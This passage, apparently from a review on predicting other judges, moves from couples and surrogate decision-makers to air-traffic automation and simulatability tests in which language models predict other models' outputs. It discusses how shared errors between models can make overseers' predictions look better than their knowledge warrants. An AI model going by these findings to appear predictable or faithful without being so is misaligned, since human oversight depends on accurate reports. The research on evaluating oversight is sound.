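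Marketers also have to predict a broad population. *How marketers can make better decisions by avoiding the false consensus effect* reports that reducing their tendency to assume others share their preferences can cut their prediction errors by more than half, but that trying to avoid it can backfire when their own preferences are vague, as with new technologies.

Projection gives the same prediction for everyone, so it cannot help a judge tell people apart. In Cronbach's terms, it can improve only elevation and stereotype accuracy.

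### The typical answer compared with knowing the person

Couples in one study predicted each other's preferences barely better than someone who knew only the typical answers would have. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, asked 58 couples to rate 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and to predict each other's ratings. The couples predicted 40.2% of the ratings exactly, while predicting the most popular rating of each item for everyone would have been right 39.9% of the time. The participants thought they had got 61.7% right.

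The older couples, who had been together for about 41 years on average, did worse than the younger ones, who had been together for about two.

| | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Correct if predicting the most popular rating in the age group | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Predictions that matched the judge's own rating | 44.4% | 50.9% |
| Correct predictions when the partners' ratings differed | 33.9% | 26.1% |

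Where the partners' tastes differed, the older participants did hardly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. They also projected their own tastes onto their partners more than the younger participants did, although the older couples' tastes were no more alike than the younger couples'. The two groups differed in age as well as in length of relationship, so the study cannot show that accuracy declines as a relationship goes on.

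The comparison is somewhat unfair to the couples, because the popular ratings came from the participants' own data, and a person has to know the typical answer to predict with it. When Scheibehenne and colleagues later asked people to predict an average person of their partner's age and sex, the younger participants named the most popular rating for only 33.4% of items, and the older ones for 44.4%. Predictions also had limited room to improve, since people repeated their own ratings only 53.1% of the time six to eight weeks later.

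Partners may also fail to use what they know. In *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) gave participants feedback about a partner's attitudes to particular products. The participants took in the feedback and adjusted how much they projected, but did not use it in their predictions.

The same comparison has practical consequences in medicine, where a relative often has to judge what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared the predictions of such surrogates with those of a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It matched patients' stated choices in 78.5%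 of cases, and the surrogates matched them in 78.4%. Some scenarios described the prognosis vaguely, so Shalowitz and colleagues had to decide how the rule applied to them.

Surrogates can know something about the patient and still be right about as often as the rule. The rule gives one answer for each scenario, so it is wrong about every patient who wants something unusual. A surrogate may be right about some of these patients and wrong about others whose wishes are ordinary. The two are equally good for a doctor who wants the highest overall accuracy, but only a surrogate has any chance of predicting unusual wishes correctly.

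### Criticism of component analysis

Funder's *Errors and Mistakes* (1987) describes how research on the accuracy of personality judgments nearly stopped after Cronbach's critique. Many psychologists found the mathematics difficult and the objections impossible to overcome, and turned to laboratory studies of how people make judgments. Funder considers this an overreaction. Cronbach had shown that researchers must separate a judge's habits of answering from the judge's knowledge of the person, which is possible and not especially hard.

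The components also may not correspond to anything psychological. *Psychological and methodological evaluation of the components of judging accuracy* (1967) compared them with laboratory tests of perception and measures of personality in 105 students. The components were unrelated to the perception tests and had only a few weak correlations with personality. They can still describe where a judge's errors lie, even if they aren't stable traits of the judge. Cronbach stressed that mathematically separate components may have common causes.

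In *Chapter 12. Accuracy*, from a book on social perception, Lee Jussim accepts that components are informative but disagrees that researchers must always measure them. Jussim points out that a simple correlation between judgments and the truth already removes many of the artifacts Cronbach identified, and that much good research, including work with the lens model, does not use components.

That is reasonable when the question is only how accurate someone is, not why. In the example of Ana and Ben, P's and Q's predictions both correlate at 0.87 with Ana's answers and at 0.50 with Ben's. The correlations remove the elevation error that counted against Q, but they still count knowing the typical answers the same as knowing the person.

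Even good differential accuracy does not prove close knowledge of an individual. Shalowitz and colleagues propose adding facts such as a patient's age and religion to their rule, which would then predict different choices for different patients using only information about how groups of people answer. General beliefs about which traits go together can have a similar effect. In a study by W. J. Crow, judges predicted both the first word a patient would miss on a vocabulary test and the highest level the patient would reach. They tended to expect the two to go together, so they could predict both well only for patients who fitted that expectation.

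Cronbach's method also requires each judge to predict more than one person. If there is only one, that person's answers are also the group's averages, so differential elevation and differential accuracy are zero whatever the judge knows. The same is true when an overseer is tested on a single AI model. Without a second model or another standard, such as the correct answers, the equation cannot separate knowledge of that model from knowledge of how models generally behave. A similar problem arises when a language model describes itself in terms that would fit almost any other.

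## Learning to predict another judge: from pairs of people to air traffic automation

In the 1960s, Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues designed experiments in which each person predicted only one partner's judgments, but the shared task had correct answers that served as an outside standard. The researchers also controlled what each person had learned about the task beforehand. Hammond, Wilkins and Todd published the design in 1966 as a way to study interpersonal learning, or what people learn about and from one another when they judge the same cases.

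Suppose the task is to estimate house prices from floor area and number of rooms. The two people first train separately, one on houses whose prices depend on floor area and the other on houses whose prices depend on the number of rooms. They then judge new houses together and see each other's estimates, without knowing that their training differed. Finally, each predicts the other's estimates for further houses.

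Dhami and Mumpower report that the pairs in one of the original studies predicted each other's answers quite well on average. Partners also had some idea of how the other person used each cue, though less than the researchers had expected for cues with a straight-line relation to the answer. But working together made the two partners' policies more alike. People who simply predict that their partner will answer as they would become more accurate as the partner starts to agree with them, so good predictions at the end of such a study don't necessarily show insight into the other person.

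### A lens with two judges

Hammond added a second judge, who uses the same cues as the first, to Brunswik's lens model. The lens model equation can then compare either judge with the criterion or the two judges with each other. To compare the judges with each other, Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, use the equation unchanged. G is the match between the two people's policies, and the R's measure how consistently each person applies their own policy.

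When one of the two judges also predicts the other's judgments, there are four sets of answers: the correct ones, the target's judgments, the predictor's own judgments and the predictor's predictions. The predictor uses the same cues for the last two, but is estimating the correct answer in one case and the target's judgment in the other. For example, a predictor could be right both that a house is worth 300,000 and that the target will say 250,000.

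### Learning about a person and learning from them

Learning about someone means becoming able to predict their answers, while learning from them means getting better at the task by watching them do it. In the house example, someone trained on floor area might notice that the other person's estimates rise with the number of rooms. If the first person uses this only to predict the other's estimates, they have learned about the other person. They have learned from the other person as well if they start considering the number of rooms in their own estimates and this makes them more accurate.

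Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments by T. C. Earle (1973) in which participants who had learned to rely only on linear cues needed to work with someone who used nonlinear cues before switching to them. Participants who started with nonlinear cues could switch to linear ones without such help.

The two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart when the other person is usually right, because their policy is then close to the correct one for the task. They are easier to tell apart when the other person has a bad habit. Someone who learns to predict the habit without adopting it has learned about the person. Someone who adopts it may predict the person just as well, but has learned the wrong thing from them.

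People can also come to agree more without predicting each other better. In a 1979 study that Dhami and Olsson summarize, Alexander taught some pairs communication techniques. These pairs reduced their disagreements more than untrained pairs did, but understood each other no better. Gillis and Moss (1978) compared patients on two combinations of psychiatric drugs. One group agreed more and reached more similar policies than the other, but the groups did not differ in how accurately they predicted their partners.

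A study by McCarthy (1977) is harder to interpret. The participants already had different policies and never saw correct answers. They assumed at first that their policies were similar, and they predicted each other well. Their policies did become more similar over the trials, so they may have predicted well partly because their initially wrong assumption gradually became more accurate.

### Why an inconsistent person is hard to predict

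When one person predicts another, the target's consistency takes the place of the task's predictability in the lens model equation. If C is zero, even a predictor who knows the target's weights exactly and applies them perfectly can only reach a correlation equal to the target's R. Suppose a predictor understands two targets equally well, with a match of 0.90 for each, and has a consistency of 0.90 in predicting both. The predictions will correlate at 0.77 with the judgments of a target whose consistency is 0.95, but at only 0.57 with those of a target whose consistency is 0.70.

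Inconsistency also makes the target harder to learn about, because each judgment the predictor observes is a less reliable sign of the target's policy. Dhami and Mumpower report that participants were more likely to learn about a more reliable partner.

The task can make people inconsistent. In the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002* (2002), Anderson and Stewart describe a meta-analysis in which less predictable tasks produced less consistent judgments. People are therefore both less accurate and harder to predict on such tasks.

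R is also low for people who consistently follow a complicated rule, so a better guide to the limit on prediction is how closely someone's answers match when they judge the same cases twice. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.64, and the variation between them is random, no prediction can correlate with either set at more than 0.80, the square root of 0.64. An automated judge with a fixed rule would give identical answers both times, so someone who knows the rule and has the same information can predict it perfectly, even if its R is low. Part of that success will appear in the C term of the lens model equation.

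### False agreement and false disagreement

In most neighborhoods, houses with more floor area also have more rooms, so the two people in the example will give similar estimates even though one looks only at area and the other only at the number of rooms. Mumpower and Hammond found in 1974 that correlated cues can produce this kind of false agreement, and that it hinders interpersonal learning. The partners see few differences that could reveal their different policies. If both also do well at the task, they have little reason to look for differences.

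The reverse is false disagreement, in which people share a policy but apply it inconsistently. It can look more serious than a real difference:

| | Match between policies (G) | Consistency of each person | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uses floor area, the other rooms; the cues correlate at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Both use only floor area | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

These figures are invented and assume that the remainders are unrelated. The pair in the first row would have trouble discovering how they differ even if they studied every disagreement, because about half of the variance in the gaps between their estimates comes from their small inconsistencies. If the cues were uncorrelated, that share would be about a tenth.

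Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who continued Hammond's research on disagreement, found that pairs agreed more when the cues were correlated but did less to reduce the differences between their policies. In other experiments, pairs brought their policies closer together but disagreed nearly as much as before, so counting disagreements alone would not have shown that they had learned anything. They kept disagreeing because they gave up their old policies faster than they took on new ones, which made them less consistent.

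Dhami and Mumpower attribute false agreement to correlated cues, while Dhami and Olsson attribute both false agreement and false disagreement to inconsistency. Inconsistency can produce false agreement on a single case, when one person's slip happens to match the other's answer. Over many cases, though, unrelated slips pull the correlation between two people's judgments toward zero. So when two people with different policies agree closely on a long series of cases, correlated cues are the more likely explanation.

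A researcher who suspects false agreement can include cases that break the usual correlation, such as a large house with few rooms. For false disagreement, it is more useful to have people judge some cases twice and see whether they disagree with themselves, since the unusual cases would not help.

### Human-Automated Judge Learning

In *Human-Automated Judge Learning* (2008), Ellen Bass and Amy Pritchett replaced one of the two people with a machine. They describe a method, HAJL, for studying how people work with automation that interprets information for them. They tried it on a simplified air traffic task of predicting conflicts, in which aircraft come too close to each other.

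HAJL keeps the three phases of the interpersonal learning experiments. In the training phase, participants learn to judge the traffic without the automation. In the interactive phase, they judge each case, see the automation's judgment and then give a revised judgment. In the prediction phase, they judge each case and predict the automation's judgment.

Unlike a human partner, the automation doesn't negotiate or move toward the participant's view, so any convergence has to come from the participant. This avoids one difficulty in interpreting the studies of pairs.

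Bass and Pritchett used a crossed design that varied two things between participants. One was the amount of sensor noise, or random error in the traffic information, during training. The other was the display, which could include information about the automation's strategy for making judgments.

The method measures several aspects of the relationship. "Conflict" in the table means disagreement with the automation, not a conflict between aircraft.

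| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Conflict | The person's first judgments with the automation's |
| Compromise | The person's first and revised judgments, to see how far they move toward the automation's |
| Adaptation | The person's first judgments over time, to see whether they approach the automation's or the correct answers |
| Actual similarity | The person's own judgments with the automation's |
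| Assumed similarity | The person's own judgments with their predictions of the automation's |
| Prediction of the automation | The person's predictions with the automation's judgments |

Compromise and adaptation are easy to confuse. A participant who defers to the automation on every case compromises completely, but may have learned nothing and would judge no better than before without it. A participant who adapts changes the judgments they make before seeing the automation's answer. The conference paper *Human-automated judgment learning*, which applies the approach to alerting systems, considers adaptation to both the automated judge and the environment. Someone who picks up the automation's mistakes adapts to the automated judge but not to the environment.

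The display affected conflict and compromise, and participants learned from the automation over time. Neither result shows that participants could predict the automation. People may defer to an automated judge because its stated strategy sounds sensible, even if they cannot work out what that strategy implies for the next case.

An earlier report, *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2002), gives another example of people using the automation's output. Men judged the traffic better than women before the automation's judgments were available, and the difference disappeared once they were. This shows that the output helped the women catch up on the task, but it doesn't show whether either group understood how the automation produced it.

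### Why better judges predicted the automation better

Participants who were better at judging the traffic themselves were also better at predicting the automation. The 2002 report calls this a trend, and the 2008 article lists it among the findings. Both describe the same kind of task and the same two manipulations, so the article may not be independent confirmation of the report.

We would expect this result if nobody had learned anything specific about the automation. Suppose the automation's policy correlates at 0.90 with the task's. One participant's policy correlates with the task's at 0.95 and another's at 0.60, and neither shares any of the automation's departures from the task. If both predict that the automation will answer as they would, the first has a match of 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.86, and the second a match of 0.54. The whole difference comes from knowledge of the task, even though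 it makes the more skilled participant look much better at understanding the automation.

Some evidence suggests that participants did predict this way. According to the 2002 report, they overestimated how close their own judgments were to the automation's, although its wording doesn't make clear whether all participants did this or mainly the better ones. People often project their own answers onto other people, and they may do the same with a machine. When the automation is accurate, projection works best for people who are good at the task.

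Skill at the task could also have helped people gain real knowledge of the automation. Someone who knows the right answer can recognize when the automation is wrong and look for a pattern in its errors. A weaker judge who disagrees with the automation can't easily tell which of them is mistaken.

Or the better participants may have been more careful. If a person applies any policy consistently, their judgments will correlate more strongly with both the correct answers and the automation's. People who paid close attention to the automation may also have learned the task from it. Using accuracy from the training phase, before participants had any contact with the automation, would rule this out.

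HAJL provides most of the measures needed to choose between these explanations. Bass and Pritchett's *Human–Automated Judgment Learning* (2009) includes consistency and knowledge (the lens model's R and G), along with actual and assumed similarity, among the mechanisms HAJL can identify. If carefulness explains the result, better judges should have a higher R in their predictions but no higher G. If they were projecting, their assumed similarity should be high, and their predictions should match the automation's judgments about as well as their own judgments do.

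High assumed similarity doesn't establish projection, because someone who understands the automation and agrees with it will have it too. Another test is whether the person's predictions still correlate with the automation's judgments after controlling for the person's own judgments, but projection alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose someone's policy correlates at 0.80 with the automation's judgments, and they use it for both their own judgments and their predictions, with a consistency of 0.90 and unrelated slips. The remaining correlation is 0.34, although they know nothing about the automation. Because their own judgments contain slips, controlling for those judgments doesn't fully remove the policy. The comparison should use the linear summaries instead, as in the loan example.

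As with the loan overseers, the most informative cases would be those where the automation is wrong. Better judges would keep some advantage on these cases if they had learned how the automation errs, but not if they knew only the task.

The sensor noise could also help because participants did not choose how much noise they trained with. If those who trained with more noise became worse at both judging the traffic and predicting the automation, it would be hard to attribute the link between the two skills to some people being more careful in general. But this result would not show whether they predicted the automation less well because they knew less about the task or because they had learned less about the automation.

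The choice of measure can change such results. *Comparing three methods of measuring human judgment performance* (Bass and Rudra, 2002) applied judgment analysis and two versions of signal detection theory to a simulated air traffic task. Signal detection theory separates the ability to detect an event from the tendency to report one. Different effects were significant under different methods, and the paper warns against relying on any one of them. A weighted sum may also describe the judgments poorly. *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis* (Yoon, He and Bolton) replaced it with a neural network for data from an air traffic conflict task, because linear assumptions can limit models of both the judge and the criterion.

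## Language models that solve the task when asked to simulate another model

Participants who judged air traffic well may have predicted the automation well for that reason alone. Tests of AI explanations have the same problem. Researchers often judge an explanation of a model by whether it helps a person or another model predict the first model's outputs, and the predictor is now often a language model that can already do the task.

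### Simulatability tests

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its output. In a simulatability test, a predictor studies explanations of a target model's behavior and then predicts the target's answers in new cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the predictor sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input and the target's output, then predicts the target's output for an altered version of that input.

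Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, who predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews and people's incomes. A student could have done well by working out whether a review was positive and assuming the network would get it right. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of cases that the network classified correctly and incorrectly, and checked that the students knew this.

They also avoided explaining the outputs that the students had to predict, because an explanation can reveal the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Suppose the question is what marathon runners may suffer if they push themselves too hard, and the explanation of the target's answer mentions that they are likely to be exhausted. A predictor can then choose "exhaustion" without learning why the target did. Explanations written by people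 leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Hase and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of explanations separately for cases with and without leakage, and averaged the two results with equal weight.

The predictor was a small language model rather than a person, because tests with people are slow and expensive. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the same reason for using language models as predictors in counterfactual tests. It still used human judgment as the standard, so language models counted as good predictors if they agreed with people.

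### The ConSim protocol

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated test for concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier through patterns in its internal activity, called concepts. Concepts have no names, so the explanation lists the words that activate each one most strongly. For a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies, the explanation listed "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth" for one concept and marked that concept as important for the class "dentist".

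The test has four steps:

1. The researchers choose 40 texts, 20 that the target classifies correctly and 20 that it gets wrong. They divide these at random into 20 learning cases and 20 test cases.
2. In the initial phase, the predictor reads a description of the task and the names of the classes. Some prompts add the concepts that matter most for each class.
3. In the learning phase, the predictor sees the learning cases with the target's answers. Some prompts add the concepts that contributed to each answer. This phase is missing from the simplest prompts.
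4. In the evaluation phase, the predictor classifies the test cases without explanations. Its score is the fraction of its answers that match the target's.

Poché and colleagues used the scores to rank methods of extracting concepts, and three different predictors gave similar rankings. But when the prompts contained the real class names, they found no difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that their main predictor, GPT-4o-mini, was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts.

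The prompt encouraged GPT-4o-mini to solve the task rather than simulate the target model. It began "You are a classifier. For each sample, you have to predict the class", and it presented the target's answers as labels, with no indication that another model had produced them.

### Above 0.7 with no information about the target

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with more kinds of explanation and different predictors. The six datasets covered professions in biographies (BIOS), film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), news topics (AG News) and emotions in short texts (Emotion and GoEmotions). The target for each was an existing classifier. BIOS and GoEmotions have 28 classes each, so the researchers used groups of three classes that the target tended to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. They drew 50 samples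 of 40 texts for each group or dataset, again with equal numbers of correct and incorrect target answers.

The predictors were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received several kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Learning cases with the target's answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | None |
| Examples | Yes | None |
| Concepts | In two of three versions | Concepts important for each class; one version adds those behind each answer |
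| Attributions | Yes | How much each word contributed to an answer |
| Rationales | Yes | A written justification of each answer, generated by a language model |

The task-only prompt says nothing about how the target behaves, yet it produced scores above 0.7 on several datasets.

Let a be the fraction of the target's correct answers that the predictor matches, and b the fraction of its errors. Each kind makes up half of the cases, so

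score = 0.5·a + 0.5·b

A predictor that always gives the correct answer has a = 1 and b = 0, and scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires a and b to add up to 1.4. Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4, which means the predictor has to match at least 40% of the target's errors. If it matches only 90% of the target's correct answers, it has to match half of the errors.

This would be hard to notice in an ordinary sample. If the target is right 95% of the time, a predictor that always gives the correct answer scores 0.95, and one that also matches 40% of the target's errors scores 0.97. If errors are oversampled to make up half the sample, the scores are 0.5 and 0.7. This balanced score no longer estimates how often the predictor would be right in normal use. But a researcher who separately reports accuracy on the target's correct answers (a) and on its errors (b) can calculate that by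 weighting a and b by the target's actual rates of correct and incorrect answers.

Poché and colleagues take the high task-only scores as evidence that the predictors rely on what they already know about the task. With this prompt, the predictors had nothing else to rely on. But a predictor that used this knowledge perfectly would have scored 0.5, so to score 0.7 it must also make some of the same mistakes as the target.

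The predictors came closest to just solving the task on IMDB. With the task-only prompt, all four gave the correct label more than 90% of the time, and across all prompts they matched the target in only 45–53% of cases. When there are two classes and the target is right on half the items, a predictor that is correct 95% of the time must match the target in 45–55% of cases, whatever its prompt contains. The predictors stayed in this range even when they were shown the target's answers to 20 other reviews, about half of them wrong.

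### Whether shared errors show similarity or knowledge

A predictor with the task-only prompt has no information about a particular target's habits. Its prediction is its own answer, so the method assumes that the target would answer every case the same way. A score of 0.7 therefore measures how similarly the two models classify the test cases.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *Do Large Language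 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These figures may not apply to Poché and colleagues' targets, which are classifiers trained for one task. Still, some texts would mislead almost any reader, such as a surgeon's biography that looks like a physician's because it mentions only a hospital and a medical degree.

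The number of classes affects how much similarity is needed. With two classes, a predictor that is wrong on an input the target also gets wrong must give the target's answer. With three, it could give either of two wrong answers. If it chose between them at random, it would have to be wrong on 80% of the inputs the target gets wrong to match the target's answer on 40% of them.

Some of the target's apparent errors may also be correct answers that were mislabeled. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had experts recheck samples from four other language datasets and found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. Even a low rate matters in a test that oversamples errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, and that the target gives the true answer 90% of the time whether or not the label is right. The target will disagree with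 140 labels, of which 45 (32%) are wrong. A predictor that always gave the true answer would match those 45 apparent errors and score about 0.66 on a balanced set, despite knowing nothing about the target.

That is within the 0.64 to 0.68 range of average scores for three of the four predictors. The match does not show that wrong labels produced those scores, since nobody has measured the rate of labeling errors in these samples. Rechecking the labels of the target's apparent errors would show how much wrong labels contribute.

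A stricter test uses cases where the predictor's own answer differs from the target's. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, selected altered questions this way so that the predictor would have to rely on the target's written reasoning. A predictor that repeats its own answers gets all such cases wrong, including those where both models are wrong but give different answers. As with the loan overseers, the test should also include cases where the two agree, so that a predictor cannot succeed by reversing its own answers.

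### How little the explanations changed

Concept explanations generally raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three points out of 100. Attributions gave a statistically significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales gave no significant gain for any of the three. Llama, the weakest predictor, did worse with every kind of explanation.

The quality of the concepts mattered little. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one extraction method described its main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", and marked that concept as evidence against the class. Another method produced "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Qwen's average score was 0.712 with either method.

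Poché and colleagues propose that the predictors mostly classify the texts on their own, and that explanations change only some of their answers. The explanations might instead add little information that the predictors did not already have. Poché and colleagues find a shared flaw in the test more plausible, because different kinds of explanation gave similarly small gains with three predictors. But those predictors gave the same answer in about 85% of cases, so their results are weaker evidence than results from three independent predictors would be.

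The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where the predictors had to separate anger from annoyance and neutral comments, or admiration from approval and caring. Scores without explanations were lower there, which left more room for improvement. The target model also had difficulty with these labels, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.541 out of 1. Poché and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis, since a predictor that cannot easily solve the task is more likely to use other information.

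The predictors may still have learned more about the task than about the target. The boundary between annoyance and anger is partly a convention of the people who labeled the data. A predictor that learns this convention will also get better at predicting any other classifier trained on the same labels.

### Telling the predictor to simulate the target

The standard prompts never told the predictors that they were simulating another model, so Poché and colleagues wrote a version that did. It asked Qwen to reproduce another classifier's output even where Qwen would disagree, and it relabeled the examples as that classifier's predictions. The texts and explanations stayed the same.

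The instruction generally lowered scores, and Poché and colleagues conclude that it does not by itself bring predictions closer to the target's behavior. They do not establish why scores fell, but Cronbach's advice to poorly informed judges suggests one possibility. A predictor that knows the target makes mistakes, but not where, loses accuracy by guessing at them. If its own answers match the target 66% of the time in a two-class task, reversing a random tenth of them lowers the score to about 63%.

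### Hiding the class names

ConSim had used another remedy, replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". A predictor that recognizes a surgeon's biography then still has to find out which label means surgeon. The task-only prompt should therefore do no better than chance, and explanations now produced clear gains in the paper's experiments.

These gains can come from decoding the labels. Poché and colleagues showed this with an invented explanation that contains nothing about how the target works. Its only concept for each class is the name of that class. When the real names are visible, the explanation only links "surgeon" to "surgeon", and average scores differed by just 0.002 from those without explanations. When the names are hidden, the same explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon", so the predictor can go back to classifying the texts itself.

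With hidden names, this explanation raised the average score by 0.138 over no explanation. The best real method, a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features), raised it by about 0.116. Some of the autoencoder's gain may reflect real information about the target, but an explanation that contained no such information produced a larger gain.

Even if the class names were removed from the explanations, a predictor that saw "tooth" and "dental" next to Class_3 could work out that it means dentist. Good concept explanations are especially likely to reveal a label's meaning this way, because a classifier that recognizes dentists probably responds to words about teeth. ConSim withholds explanations from the test cases, which prevents the leakage that Hase and colleagues described in 2020, but a predictor that learns a label's meaning from one case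 can apply it to all the others.

### Recommendations and the limits of the evidence

Poché and colleagues recommend oversampling the target's errors. They also recommend including an explanation that only leaks the labels, to check whether real methods do better. They advise using tasks that are new or hard for the predictor, drawing enough samples for stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. They suggest using several predictors, reporting results for each, and preferring the more capable ones.

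The last recommendation has a drawback when the target is a capable language model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger predictor would share more of the target's errors, so it could score higher without knowing more about the target. Comparing each predictor's score with its task-only score would reveal this, because the task-only score is based on the predictor's own answers.

The predictors in the 2026 experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, and their training data probably included similar tasks. Larger models might make better use of explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different problem, predicting whether a given edit to a prompt would change a target's behavior. Three tools for reading the target's internal activity did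 not improve their predictions overall. The tools' outputs changed individual answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

The same may have happened in Poché and colleagues' experiments. As they point out, their results do not show that the explanations went unused. Predictions under different prompts agreed in 77–90% of cases, so 10–23% of the answers changed from one prompt to another. If an explanation changes 15% of the answers in a two-class task and raises the score by two points, it has corrected 8.5% of the predictions and made 6.5% wrong. The predictor has then used the explanation in about one case in seven, even though the average gain is small.

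## Do explanations and examples improve predictions of a language model?

A predictor that is right in 80% of cases with an explanation might be right in 78% without it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared predictions that used an explanation with predictions from the input alone. A case scores 1 if only the prediction with the explanation is right, −1 if only the prediction without it is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score, called the simulatability gain, equals the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

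A predictor that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 70% can gain 30. To put both on one scale, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalized gain |
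|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A normalized gain of 0.30 means that the explanations reduced the number of errors by 30%, counting any new ones they caused. Dividing by a small baseline error rate also magnifies noise. If sampling error shifts the measured gain by one percentage point, the normalized gain shifts by about 3 points at a baseline accuracy of 0.70, but by 10 points at 0.90.

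### What the baseline removes and what it misses

The baseline accounts for what the predictor already knew, because that knowledge contributes to accuracy both with and without the explanation or examples. If an overseer predicts by solving the task and an explanation doesn't change the predictions, the gain is zero, even if the overseer shares some of the target's mistakes.

But an explanation can improve predictions without providing any information specific to the target model. If it includes the fact that chest pain during exercise is a sign of heart disease, a predictor that lacked this fact will do better on the next patient, whichever competent model it is predicting. The improvement alone doesn't show how much of the match between the predictions and the model's answers comes from knowledge of the task and how much comes from knowledge of the model.

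An explanation may also give away the answer. Hase and colleagues adjust for this leakage by giving the cases with it, as a group, the same weight as the cases without it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that this adjustment can fail when leakage is very frequent. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the remaining 30 cases determine half of the score.

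Researchers can instead choose a task in which prior knowledge is useless. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions in 20 test cases where neither knowledge of the subject nor visual intuition could help. Accuracy above chance then implies that participants understood something about the AI's rule. The drawback is that people mostly use language models for tasks they already know something about.

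### A test of 18 language models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets. Six call for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of related cases from each dataset. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.

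The target answered the first case and explained its answer. A predictor saw the first case and the answer, then predicted the target's answer to the second case, once with the target's explanation and once without it. The results are averages over five language models used as predictors.

Explanations raised accuracy for every target, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (a normalized gain of 11% to 37%). The table shows some of the results and the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation.

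| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain grew steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but larger models did not generally explain their own behavior better. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest normalized gain, at 36.5%.

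A predictor cannot reach a normalized gain of 100% if the target sometimes answers the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from two targets and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the target's most common answer. Its normalized gain would be 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations therefore produced about 46% of the achievable improvement for Qwen and 38% for Gemma, although their normalized gain was almost the same for both targets.

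The normalized gain also varied widely between datasets. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30%.

### How much a single example tells the predictor

In this test, the predictor had the target's answer to the first case whether or not it also had an explanation. The gain therefore measures how much an explanation improves predictions beyond that one example.

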